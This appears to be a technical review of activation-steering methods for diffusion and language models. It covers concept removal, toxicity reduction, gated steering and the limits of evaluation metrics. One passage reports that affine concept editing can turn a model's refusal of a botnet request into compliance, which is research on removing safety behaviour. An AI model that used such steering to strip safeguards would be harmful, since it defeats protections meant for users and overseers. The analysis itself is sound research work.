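The last term is the change in the output, and it depends on a. If each quantity were a single number, and the derivative were 0.8 for a picture of the concept and 0.1 for an unrelated picture, the same shift of 2 would change their outputs by 1.6 and 0.2. So plain CAA could leave an unrelated image unchanged if the later layers happened to be insensitive to the vector's direction on that image.

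The DMD2 results suggest that they don't ignore blur. This makes sense, because a picture of anything can be sharp or blurred. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did find some selectivity of this kind in a language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences through it and measured how far steering moved the activations at each layer. The plain methods, including CAA, separated the two groups slightly.

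### How much the blurring result proves

The vector in this experiment runs from "banana" to "blurry banana". Both prompts in a pair mention the banana, so the banana largely cancels out and leaves the blur. The six vectors should therefore be nearly identical, and it was almost certain before the experiment that they would also blur a picture of a dog.

The experiment still fairly demonstrates that plain CAA cannot follow a rule such as "if there is a banana, blur the picture". The vector can encode the blur but not the condition. Different contrast pairs would not help much. Using blurred pictures of other things as the target set would put the banana into the vector, but the vector would then remove bananas and still blur everything.

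This is weaker evidence about ordinary concept removal, where the vector represents the concept itself. Subtracting a Snoopy vector from a picture without Snoopy might barely change it. That has to be measured separately, and the Snoopy results below are better evidence.

The samples are also small, with 16 related test prompts for each concept and one list of 16 unrelated prompts, apparently used for all six. This is enough to establish an effect that is plainly visible in the pictures, but not to establish that the two groups changed by exactly the same amount. The unrelated prompts are also easy cases, because all of them are far from the six concepts except "Rocket launching into the sky", which is close to astronauts. The list has no pears to compare with the bananas, for example, or palaces to compare with the castles.

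Finally, DMD2 takes only one step. In a model with 30 or 40 steps, steering usually adds the vector again at each step, so the damage could build up, but later steps could also repair some of it. Fine detail forms late, so a model steered only in its early steps might well sharpen the picture again. We can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

### A story that turned into code

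Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran a similar test on text, again with bananas in place of offensive material. The source set was 32 sentences about bananas, and the target set was 32 refusals, such as "I cannot answer this query as it violates content guidelines." The steered model was supposed to avoid bananas and otherwise write normally.

After the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model began a story about an old man who lived in a forest. This text needed no steering, but with plain CAA at a strength of 1, the model wrote about having to create an instance of a "User" class, a phrase from computer programming. Inference-time intervention also turned the story into code. Steering was needed when the text was about a monkey that loves eating bananas, but the model steered with CAA went on writing about bananas. The same two failures occurred in the example with two patches.

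The contrast pairs were much worse than in the image experiment. A fact about bananas and a refusal differ in topic, tone, grammatical person and nearly everything else, so the vector includes all those differences. The steered story switched to "I", possibly because the refusals are mostly in the first person. But this is a single continuation of each of two prompts, so it is only an illustration.

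Tests on toxic language provide the measurements. Rodríguez and colleagues built CAA vectors from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and applied them at a strength of 1. They recorded how often the model's answers to a set of provocative prompts were toxic, its accuracy on MMLU, and its perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which should have been unaffected. These are the results for DeepSeek-7B:

| Layers steered | Toxic answers | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
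|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 48.3% | 8.5 |
| Middle layer only | 19.1% | 44.8% | 8.7 |
| All layers | 0.3% | 23.1% | over 1,000 |

Steering the middle layer did not reduce toxicity. Steering all the layers almost eliminated it, but also ruined the model, whose MMLU score fell to about the 25 percent expected from guessing. Rodríguez and colleagues discount the low toxicity because random sentences would also be non-toxic.

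CAA applies the same shift to every input, including those that didn't need it, and the damage depends heavily on where in the network the shift is applied. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied CAA to the attention outputs of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxic answers fell from 25.5 to 12.1 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 60.8 to 59.5 percent. Applying it at the same strength to the outputs of the feed-forward networks reduced toxicity to zero, but MMLU accuracy fell below 25 percent and perplexity rose above 100.

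### What removing Snoopy does to other subjects

Konovalova and colleagues measured how much images of other subjects change when a concept is removed in the ordinary way, by subtracting its vector. They removed Snoopy from FLUX.1 schnell at several strengths and generated five other subjects under the same steering, using 80 prompts and nine random seeds for each. They switched off the rule that normally weakens the steering of the transformer blocks on prompts unrelated to Snoopy, which they describe as applying a constant strength everywhere.

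In the table, the FID columns compare each subject's steered images with the unsteered images from the same prompts and seeds, so 0 would mean no change. The CLIP columns measure how well the images match the name of their own subject.

| Strength | CLIP, Snoopy | CLIP, mean of the other five | FID, Mickey Mouse | FID, SpongeBob | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
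| Unsteered | 28.0 | 25.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 25 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 25.7 | 39 | 37 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| 15 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 46 | 43 | 36 | 34 | 35 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 25.5 | 52 | 47 | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 25.1 | 62 | 53 | 46 | 41 | 50 |

The images at strength 0 differ from the unsteered ones because SHIFT also steers the text encoder's summary of the prompt, and Konovalova and colleagues left that steering on throughout.

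All five subjects drift further from their original images with every increase in strength. No range of strengths removes Snoopy and leaves the others unchanged. At a strength of 10, Snoopy's CLIP score has fallen by less than half as much as it does at 25, but the other subjects have already gone through most of their change. The average FID over the five subjects is 33 at a strength of 10 and 50 at 25.

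Similarity to Snoopy only partly predicts how much a subject's images change. Mickey Mouse, another cartoon animal, has the highest FID in every row. But the legislator, who doesn't resemble Snoopy, changes more than the dog at every strength from 10 upwards and more than Pikachu at 25. The legislator's CLIP score also falls the most of the five, from 21.9 to 20.7. This fits the constant-shift argument, in which an image gets the full shift however little it has to do with the concept. The fit isn't perfect, because SHIFT restores each token's activation to its original length after the shift, so the actual displacement varies somewhat.

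This experiment is better evidence about concept removal than the blurring experiment because the vector represents the concept itself, the model takes four steps, and there are 720 images of each subject. The unintended changes are also milder. The steered model still produces recognisable dogs and legislators, whereas DMD2 blurred everything.

Removing a concept from an image that does show it can also change other parts of the image. Konovalova and colleagues removed glasses, hats and smiles from pictures of people, then measured how much the rest of each picture changed. They used LPIPS and the similarity of features from DINOv2, an image network trained without captions. The figures are averages over the three removals.

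| Strength | Object still present | LPIPS outside the region | DINOv2 similarity outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 72% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 49% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Without steering, the object was present in 85 percent of the images, so a strength of 10 removed it from only about one image in twenty, but the rest of the picture already changed noticeably. When steering was strong enough to remove the object from half the images, the surroundings changed about twice as much as they did at strength 10. Konovalova and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept may alter the pose, composition and background, and they don't offer SHIFT as a tool for editing one part of a picture.

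### Why FID against photographs can stay flat

Papers on concept removal often report a reassuring FID for unrelated images. They steer the model on thousands of ordinary captions, usually from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compute the FID between the steered images and the real photographs. Steering barely changes this score. With a nudity vector at a strength of 25, and the same rule switched off, the FID of FLUX.1 schnell rose from 31.6 to 32.2. At a strength of 35, it reached only 32.5. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from nudity, its FID improved from 14.0 to between 13.0 and 13.3.

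These figures don't show that the images stayed the same, because the unsteered images aren't part of the comparison. Two sets of images can be equally far from the photographs and still be far from each other. Suppose each set's features had only two dimensions and all the covariances were equal, so that FID was just the squared distance between the means. Put the photographs at (0, 0), the unsteered images at (5, 0) and the steered images at (4, 3). Then

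FID(unsteered, photographs) = 5² + 0² = 25

FID(steered, photographs) = 4² + 3² = 25

FID(steered, unsteered) = (5 − 4)² + (0 − 3)² = 10

The score against photographs is unchanged, although the whole set has moved.

If you ran the unsteered model twice on the same captions with different starting noise, nearly every picture would differ between runs, but the FID against photographs would stay about the same.

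FID can also improve while images match their captions less well. When Konovalova and colleagues removed seven kinds of harmful content from FLUX.1 schnell at once, with the usual rule switched on, the FID against photographs improved from 31.6 to 30.4 (lower is better). But the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, fell slightly, from 31.6 to 30.8.

Comparing individual images gives a different impression, because steering also changes pictures it should have left alone. Gaintseva and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared steered and unsteered versions of each picture. The LPIPS between versions was about 0.45 for pictures in Van Gogh's style and about 0.30 for pictures in the styles of other artists, such as Picasso and Rembrandt. The other artists' pictures therefore changed about two-thirds as much as the Van Gogh ones, even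 though this method adjusts its strength for each patch. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, still recognised the other artists' styles 86 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent before steering, so steering mostly preserved their styles even though it often changed the particular picture.

Whether this matters depends on the use. A company that blocks nudity in a public image generator can probably accept it, because its customers never see the picture they would otherwise have got. They need images that look good and match their prompts, which is roughly what FID and the CLIP score measure. Someone who wants to remove the hat from a person in a particular picture needs the rest of the picture to stay the same, and an unchanged FID is almost irrelevant to that.

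### What the other measures can miss

The CLIP score is even less sensitive than FID to this kind of change. In the Snoopy table, the average CLIP score for the other five subjects is the same at a strength of 15 as without steering, although the FID against their original images has risen to between 34 and 46. A steered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so it matches the word "dog" as well as before. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) treats the CLIP score as a measure of overall agreement with the prompt, and scores detail separately with models that predict human ratings.

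Methods with similar CLIP scores can also produce images that people judge very differently. Rodríguez and colleagues compared two learned steering methods, LinEAS and Lin-AcT, that gave DMD2's images a particular style. LinEAS had a CLIP score of 0.30 and Lin-AcT 0.29, and their images were about equally similar to the unsteered ones. Ten people chose the image that best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the original. They picked LinEAS 63.3 percent of the time, and Lin-AcT and a third method at most 24.4 percent of the time each.

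The scale of the score also varies between papers. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains that the official version multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5, giving typical values around 0.75, but some papers leave this out and report values around 0.3. This is probably why unsteered Snoopy images score 74.3 in the SDXL results of Gaintseva and colleagues and 28.0 here, since 74.3 divided by 2.5 is 29.7. A five-point drop on the unmultiplied scale is equivalent to a 12.5-point drop on the official one.

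The blurring experiment uses the CLIP score in an unusual way, since it compares a picture of a dog with a text that doesn't describe the dog. Such comparisons can mislead. In *Chameleon* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models faster, an early version of the scoring program mistakenly compared each image with another image's caption, and the two most degraded versions of the model got the highest scores. A rise in similarity to "A blurry image" could also come partly from general damage rather than blur. The main finding still stands because the sample pictures do show blur, which the score alone wouldn't prove.

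Comparing a steered image with its unsteered version gives the most direct evidence of collateral change. An unsteered run with the same prompt and starting noise produces the same image again, so any difference comes from the steering. But the similarity score in the DMD2 experiment reduces each image to one vector, so it may miss small local changes. Neither that score nor LPIPS can distinguish a successful edit from a ruined image.

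LPIPS compares images position by position, so it can be high even when a dog has only moved slightly to the left. A value of 0.30 would also be easier to interpret alongside the LPIPS between two unsteered images made from the same prompt with different noise. If the two values were close, steering would have replaced the picture with another one of the same subject.

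## Can the shift be confined to where the concept appears?

The shift can be only partly confined to where the concept appears. When the shift depends on the activation it is applied to, steering can remove more of a concept for the same damage, and it spares many inputs that never showed the concept. But even these selective methods change unrelated parts of a picture, and whole pictures unrelated to the concept.

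Some of these methods use each activation to calculate how far it needs to move. Others multiply CAA's constant vector by a gate, a number that should be close to zero wherever no change is needed.

### Setting a behaviour to a fixed level

Plain CAA adds αr to every activation, where r is the mean difference and α the strength. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that this ignores how much of the behaviour the activation already contains. Their method, affine concept editing, deletes the activation's component along r and then puts back a chosen amount:

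v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

Here proj(x) is the part of x that lies along r, and r⁻ is the mean activation for examples without the behaviour. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, here proj(r⁻). Directional ablation, an existing method, deletes proj(x) without adding this constant, which assumes that a value of zero means the behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues see no reason to assume this, because typical activations are often far from zero.

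Suppose the mean activation is (3, 5) for prompts that a model refuses and (1, 5) for prompts that it answers, so that r = (2, 0). The two activations from the example in the previous section, (3, 4) and (−0.5, 4), then change as follows:

| Method | (3, 4) becomes | (−0.5, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, α = 1 | (5, 4) | (1.5, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Affine editing, α = 0 | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
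| Affine editing, α = 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

CAA keeps the gap of 3.5 between the two activations. Affine editing removes this gap, and α sets the level of the behaviour. An α of 0 gives the average of the answered prompts, and an α of 1 gives the average of the refused prompts.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten open models, using another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Without steering, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave career advice but refused to write a botnet, a program that takes over other people's computers. CAA with α = 1 made it refuse both requests. Affine editing made it answer both at α = 0 and refuse both at α = 1. The control was imperfect because the model treated harmful and harmless prompts nearly equally only at values slightly outside that range, about −0.5 and 1.5. In one recurrent model, directional ablation produced gibberish while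 affine editing produced readable text, which supports the argument about the constant.

This method avoids the problem of a constant that is too small for some inputs and too large for others, but it still changes unrelated inputs. In the example, it moves (−0.5, 4) to (1, 4) even at α = 0. This suits a user who wants every prompt to get the same treatment, but not one who wants a picture of a dog to stay as it was.

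### Subtracting what each patch contains

To remove a concept, CASteer takes the dot product of the steering vector s with each patch's cross-attention output c, which measures how much of the concept the patch contains. Gaintseva and colleagues then subtract β times the patch's projection onto s:

c′ = c − β(s · c)s

For the patch (3, 4) and the direction s = (1, 0), the dot product is 3. With β = 1, the patch becomes (3, 4) − 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 4), which has no component in the concept's direction. With β = 2, it becomes (−3, 4), the mirror image of the original patch, with the same length of 5.

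Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2 in all their main experiments because reflection preserves the activation's length and its component at right angles to s. This is a reason to prefer reflection to other large shifts, but it doesn't explain why a patch without Snoopy should have a projection of −3. They found that smaller values of β removed less of the concept. Based on Marshall and colleagues' argument, this may be because patches without the concept typically have a negative projection, so stopping at zero doesn't go far enough. Reflection would still overshoot on some patches and undershoot on others, because it only flips the sign of each patch's original projection.

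The formula also changes patches that have a negative projection. With β = 1, the patch (−0.5, 4) becomes (0, 4), and with β = 2 it becomes (0.5, 4), so a method meant to remove the concept has added some. Gaintseva and colleagues prevent this by clipping, which means replacing every negative projection with zero:

c′ = c − max(β(s · c), 0)s

The patch (−0.5, 4) now stays as it is, while (3, 4) still becomes (−3, 4). *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a similar rule for language models. Its method rotates activations instead of adding to them, and one variant rotates an activation only if it already points towards the feature.

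Without clipping, steering multiplies the activation by the matrix I − βssᵀ. In SDXL and Sana, where CASteer uses one vector per layer, a developer can multiply this matrix into the layer's weights in advance, so steering takes no extra time. Clipping rules this out because it treats positive and negative projections differently, which no single matrix can do.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested whether the projection matters by comparing it with a constant shift on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP scores below use the multiplied scale, on which unsteered Snoopy images score 78.5. The third column compares steered with unsteered images of Mickey Mouse. The last column comes from separate runs that removed nudity, and compares photographs with images generated from ordinary captions.

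| Shift | CLIP, Snoopy | FID, Mickey Mouse | FID against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | – | 14.0 |
| Constant, strength 1 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 14.1 |
| Constant, strength 2 | 72.7 | 141.1 | 55.3 |
| Projection, β = 2 | 45.8 | 93.0 | 13.3 |
| Projection, β = 2, clipped | 48.5 | 89.6 | 13.0 |

At strength 2, the constant shift lowered the Snoopy score by less than 6 points, while the projection lowered it by more than 30. The constant shift also changed Mickey Mouse more than the projection did. Because the projection was better on both counts, a different choice of strength can't explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that an image model benefits from a shift that depends on the patch.

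Clipping should help most with subjects that have little in common with Snoopy, since more of their patches should have negative projections. The results fit this: clipping lowered the FID for legislators from 41 to 37 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 27 to 20 on SDXL and from 25 to 20 on Sana. For Mickey Mouse, the FID fell slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and rose slightly on the other two models. Mickey Mouse presumably shares features with Snoopy, since both are cartoon animals, and if his patches have positive projections, clipping doesn't protect them.

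### A gate trained on examples

The projection measures how far an activation points along the steering vector, which works when the vector represents the thing to detect. In the blurring experiment on DMD2 it would not work, because the vector represents blur and the condition is a banana. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore train a separate detector. Their method, dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), builds a gate for each layer as follows:

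1. Run the model on the source set, which shows the concept, and on the control set, which should stay unchanged, and record the layer's activations.
2. Average each recording over all tokens or patches, which leaves one vector per prompt.
3. Reduce each vector to five numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Fit a logistic classifier that outputs values near 1 for source examples and near 0 for control examples.

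The classifier has the form h(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ · t + b))), where t is an activation and training sets the weights θ and the constant b. During generation, the program applies it to every token or patch separately and blends the original activation with the steered one:

t′ = (1 − h) · t + h · (t + λv) = t + hλv

The second form shows that with CAA, the gate multiplies the strength λ. Suppose θ = (2, 0), b = −3, λ = 1 and the steering vector is (−2, 0). The patch (3, 4) has a gate value of 0.95 and moves to about (1.1, 4). The patch (−0.5, 4) has a gate value of 0.02 and hardly moves. Training the gate doesn't use the target set, so the gate can detect bananas while the vector encodes "blurred".

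If the classifier learns nothing, its output stays around 0.5 and the method becomes plain CAA at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues confirmed this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the training activations. A user can also skip layers where the classifier does badly on held-out examples. In the image experiment, the researchers required 75 percent accuracy.

The toxicity experiment used 32 sentences for each of the source, target and control sets. It compared the methods at the strength that gave each the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5 percent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave toxic answers 25.50 percent of the time without steering, 13.67 percent with CAA and 8.64 percent with gated CAA. MMLU accuracy was almost the same with the gate (59.8 percent) as without it (60.0 percent). At these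 settings, the gate reduced toxicity further for about the same damage because it allowed stronger steering.

A gated shift has to be stronger than an ungated one. Toxic sentences contain many harmless words, so the difference between the average toxic sentence and the average harmless one understates the difference between a toxic word and a harmless word. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens the gate rated clearly toxic and those it rated clearly harmless was 2.84 times the distance between the two sentence averages.

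The gate also helped other steering methods. Adding it to inference-time intervention lowered toxicity on Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 16.50 to 11.79 percent. But it did not make the same model's feed-forward outputs a suitable place to steer, since CAA applied there pushed MMLU scores below the level of guessing with or without the gate.

In the banana test on text, the model with the gate continued the old man's story as a story, whereas plain CAA had turned it into text about programming. The sentence about the monkey no longer led to more bananas, but the model continued it with text about numbered computer files. The gate had selected the right prompt, but the vector, built from banana facts and refusals, was as crude as before.

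### Other conditional methods for text

Several earlier methods steer a language model only on some inputs. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses one vector for the behaviour and another for the condition that should trigger it. While the model reads the prompt, CAST checks once whether the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector passes a threshold. If it does, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later token. Otherwise, it leaves the whole reply alone. It therefore cannot respond to a reply that turns toxic halfway through. According to the paper, the results also depend heavily on the settings.

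MERA trains a classifier for the unwanted behaviour and makes the smallest shift that brings the classifier's estimate below a chosen limit. It leaves activations unchanged if their estimate is already below the limit and shifts the others more the further they exceed it, much as CASteer's clipped projection does. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that is meant to turn activations from harmful prompts into a refusal shift and those from harmless prompts into a shift of nearly zero.

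Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared all three with CAA under the limits on perplexity and MMLU described above. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| Plain CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
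| CAA with the DSAS gate | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

The DSAS gate gave the lowest figure on each model. But making a method conditional doesn't guarantee an improvement. Plain CAA beat all three rival methods on Gemma and two of them on the larger Qwen. On Gemma, CAST's trigger often stayed off, so the model kept both its abilities and most of its toxicity. AlphaSteer has many more parameters to learn, a handicap with so few training sentences. DSAS's developers also ran the rival methods, each of which might do better if its own developers ran it or if it had more data.

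All these gates apply every component of the vector wherever they steer, a limitation that *GAPS* (2026) points out in CAST and DSAS. If a vector for hats also partly represents girls, a gate that opens for hats steers toward both. *GAPS* instead uses a separate gate for each number in the activation and updates each gate at every generation step.

### Blur that spreads past the banana

On DMD2, plain CAA blurred unrelated pictures about as much as pictures of the chosen concept. With the DSAS gate, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that similarity to "A blurry image" rose much more for pictures of the concept, and the unrelated pictures stayed closer to their unsteered versions. In the samples, the bananas blur more as the strength increases, while most of the other pictures stay sharp. Both versions used the same vector, so the improvement comes from the gate.

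This shows that a gate can distinguish a prompt about a banana from one about a waterfall. A prompt about a pear might still open the gate, because none of the control prompts used to train it mention fruit.

Within a picture of a banana, the gate is much less selective, although it has a separate value for every patch. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues mapped these values for one such picture and found them highest over the banana but still clearly raised in the rest of the image, so the blur spread there too. In the picture without a banana, the values were low everywhere.

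The training procedure probably contributes to this. Each source example is an average over all the patches of a banana picture, including the table and the wall behind it, and the classifier is trained to label the whole average "banana", with no labels for individual patches. The U-Net also passes information between patches, so the activation for a patch of tablecloth may carry some information about the banana on it by the time it reaches the gate.

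Text allowed a more exact measurement, because people had already marked the toxic passages in 2,000 online comments. Given a toxic word and a harmless word from the same comment, the gate gives the toxic word the higher value 70 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance. So a gate trained on whole sentences learns something about where a concept appears, but not enough to confine the shift to those words.

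### Gating by the prompt

SHIFT, the method for the FLUX.1 transformers, combines two signals. The first is the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vector of the prompt and that of the concept's name. The second comes from a linear classifier for each block, trained on the text activations of the contrast pairs, which gives a probability p that the concept is present. Konovalova and colleagues calculate the strength α as

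α = γ · η · c

where γ is a base strength, c is the cosine limited to the range from 0 to 0.15, and η = p/(1 − p), limited to the range from 0 to 20. If the base strength is 225, the cosine is 0.2 and p is 0.5, then c = 0.15, η = 1 and α = 33.75. With a cosine of 0.03 and p = 0.2, the strength is only about 1.7, and with a negative cosine it is zero.

The upper limit on the cosine prevents excessive steering on prompts that match the concept closely. Without it, a model steered away from nudity sometimes removed the person altogether. The lower limit doesn't prevent all steering on unrelated prompts, because their cosines scatter around zero and about half are slightly positive, which still causes a little steering. Steering was completely off for 44 to 77 percent of ordinary captions, depending on the concept. For artists' styles, which resemble one another more, Konovalova and colleagues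 also switch off steering whenever the cosine is below 0.2.

Steering still worked when prompts referred to Snoopy without naming him, which suggests that a gate that reads the prompt can be more than a keyword filter. For "the Peanuts dog", the CLIP score for "Snoopy" fell from 25.4 to 16.7, compared with a fall from 28.0 to 14.4 when the prompt used the name. The tests didn't include prompts optimised to get past the gate.

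The prompt part of the gate can limit steering to certain requests, but not to certain parts of a picture. If a prompt asks for Snoopy beside a legislator, the gate opens and the legislator may change too, because every image patch can attend to the steered text.

Konovalova and colleagues removed nudity from FLUX.1 schnell with and without the prompt signal to see what the signal adds. The last two columns show quality on ordinary captions.

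| Setting | Body parts detected | FID against photographs | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| No prompt gate, strength 25 | 112 | 32.1 | 31.42 |
| No prompt gate, strength 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| Prompt gate, base strength 225 | 124 | 31.80 | 31.51 |
| Prompt gate, base strength 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |

The second and last rows make the fairest comparison, because the amount removed is nearly the same in both. The gated version is slightly better on all three measures. At the strongest setting of each version, the gated one removes somewhat less but also loses somewhat less quality. FID against photographs is also a poor test of a gate, because it doesn't measure whether individual pictures stay the same, which is what the gate is supposed to ensure.

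Konovalova and colleagues conclude that the prompt gate is optional for removing a single concept but essential for removing several at once, because each concept then needs its own switch. The reasoning is plausible, but they report no run that removes several concepts without the gate for comparison.

They tested the classifier separately, in the variant of SHIFT that steers the attention output. At a base strength of 250, adding the classifier cut the number of detected body parts from 230 to 122. The quality figures are hard to use because they report an FID of 68.7 for the version with the classifier in this comparison and 33.9 in another, though the strength and all the detection counts are the same. The same base strength also doesn't mean equal steering with and without the classifier, because η exceeds 1 whenever p is above 0.5.

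### Dogs and legislators that still change

The Snoopy test shows more directly what happens to individual subjects. For comparison, the table repeats the strongest of the ungated FLUX.1 schnell results from the previous section. The last row is for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose unsteered Snoopy images score 29.2, compared with 28.0 for FLUX.1 schnell. The FID columns compare steered and unsteered images of each subject.

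| Model and setting | CLIP, Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, no prompt gate, 25 | 16.7 | 62 | 53 | 46 | 41 | 50 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, gated, 225 | 15.0 | 71 | 76 | 54 | 65 | 57 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, gated, 250 | 14.4 | 72 | 75 | 54 | 65 | 57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, gated, 50 | 18.8 | 37 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 2 |

On FLUX.1 schnell, all five subjects changed more with the gate than without it. However, the gated runs also removed Snoopy more completely, and stronger removal brought more collateral change in the ungated runs too, so this does not prove that the gate does harm. Extending the trend between the two strongest ungated settings to a Snoopy score of 15.0 gives an FID of about 58 for legislators and 44 for dogs, compared with 57 and 65 with the gate. By this rough estimate, which extrapolates beyond the last measurement,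 the gate made no difference to legislators and increased the change to dogs.

The gate itself seems to have worked as intended. Konovalova and colleagues report that it opened fully on every Snoopy prompt, with a median strength of 28. On prompts for the other five subjects, it closed completely 47 percent of the time, and the median strength was about 1. Steering that weak should hardly change a picture, since even a constant strength of 10 had produced an FID of only 29 for dogs.

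Raising the base strength from 225 to 250 left the FID for legislators at exactly 56.63. If the gated shift were changing these pictures, a stronger shift should have changed them at least slightly more, so something else must account for most of the difference. SHIFT also steers the text encoder's summary of the prompt, but in the earlier runs that steering alone gave legislators an FID of only 12. The FLUX.1 schnell results are therefore weak evidence about how well or badly the gate protects other subjects.

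The results for FLUX.1 dev don't settle the question either. The gated version removed Snoopy more completely than the ungated one, with a CLIP score of 13.8 instead of 17.0. But the two versions have identical FIDs, to two decimal places, for all five other subjects, while their CLIP scores differ. Different images are unlikely to produce five matching FIDs, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

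The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are the best evidence for the gate. The legislators are almost unchanged, with an FID of 2, and the dogs change far less than on FLUX.1, while the Snoopy score still falls by more than 10 points. Mickey Mouse again changes most. Without an ungated run on the same model, one can't tell how much of this is due to the gate, but an FID of 2 would be surprising if a constant shift had reached every picture.

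### Van Gogh and the problem of unequal strengths

In the Van Gogh test by Gaintseva and colleagues, clipped CASteer changed other artists' pictures by an LPIPS of 0.30. UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which rewrites some of the model's attention weights with a formula, changed them by only 0.05, so on that figure alone it appears to affect other artists' pictures much less.

The table also shows how often GPT-4o recognised each style after the edit. RECE also edits the weights directly, concept ablation fine-tunes the model, and SAFREE removes the concept from the text vectors.

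| Method | LPIPS, Van Gogh prompts | LPIPS, other artists | Van Gogh recognised | Other artists recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 95% | 95% |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.05 | 95% | 98% |
| RECE | 0.31 | 0.08 | 80% | 93% |
| Concept ablation | 0.30 | 0.13 | 65% | 90% |
| SAFREE | 0.42 | 0.31 | 35% | 85% |
| CASteer, clipped | 0.44 | 0.30 | 25% | 86% |

UCE spared the other artists, but GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh exactly as often as before. From UCE to SAFREE, each method removes more of Van Gogh's style than the one above it and also changes the other artists more, so the methods may differ mainly in how strongly they intervene. Comparing UCE's 0.05 with CASteer's 0.30 is therefore not a fair test of their side effects, because UCE did not remove the style.

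The table doesn't show whether UCE or CASteer is more selective, because it doesn't show how much UCE would change images in Picasso's style if it were made strong enough to remove Van Gogh's style. Lowering β would make CASteer remove less and presumably change other pictures less. At the same level of removal as concept ablation, it might then change them more or less than concept ablation does.

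SAFREE and CASteer are close enough in strength to compare. They change the other artists almost equally, and CASteer removes slightly more of Van Gogh. The recognition rates for Van Gogh are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 pictures per method. The gap between 25 and 35 percent may therefore be a difference of only two pictures.

The gap was larger for Kelly McKernan, a living artist whose style GPT-4o recognised 80 percent of the time in the unedited model's images. Clipped CASteer reduced this to 5 percent and changed images in the style of other modern artists by an LPIPS of 0.28. SAFREE removed less of McKernan's style, reducing recognition to 40 percent, but changed the other images more, by 0.39. UCE again left recognition at 80 percent and changed the other images by 0.03.

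## Is the averaged, straight-line shift the right one?

A gate changes how far each activation moves, but the direction still comes from an average. The mean difference may not be the best fixed vector to add. Any fixed vector may also be inadequate, since a concept with several stages, such as ageing, may not follow a straight line through the activations. In the experiments so far, vectors fitted to a model's output did much better than averaged ones. Steering along a curve also gave better images than steering along a line, although the curve may not be the only reason.

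### Averaged vectors against fitted ones

Meral and colleagues computed fixed vectors for the same purpose in two ways. Other developers had tuned six image models and two video models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise a score called the reward. The researchers kept each model's original weights, added the same vectors to the block outputs for every prompt and token, and measured how much of the tuned model's gain in reward this recovered.

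The averaged vectors correspond to CAA's. To compute them, the researchers run the tuned and original models on the same noisy latents and prompts, subtract one model's block outputs from the other's, and average the differences.

The fitted vectors start from this average, and gradient descent then adjusts them. These models predict a velocity instead of the noise. If x₀ is the clean latent and ε the noise, the noisy latent is x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the velocity is its rate of change, ε − x₀. The researchers take images that the tuned model has made, add noise to them again, and minimise

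L(s) = E ‖ v_s(x_t, t, y) − v_RL(x_t, t, y) ‖²

Here y is the prompt, v_s is the original model's prediction with the vectors s added, v_RL is the tuned model's prediction, and E is the average over prompts, images and noise. The fit does not use the reward.

| Model | What the training rewarded | Gain recovered, averaged | Gain recovered, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61% | 91% |
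| Same, with no penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference | 71% | 95% |
| Same | Correct text in the image | 22% | 94% |
| Same | Correct objects and their arrangement | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1 dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 65% | 90% |
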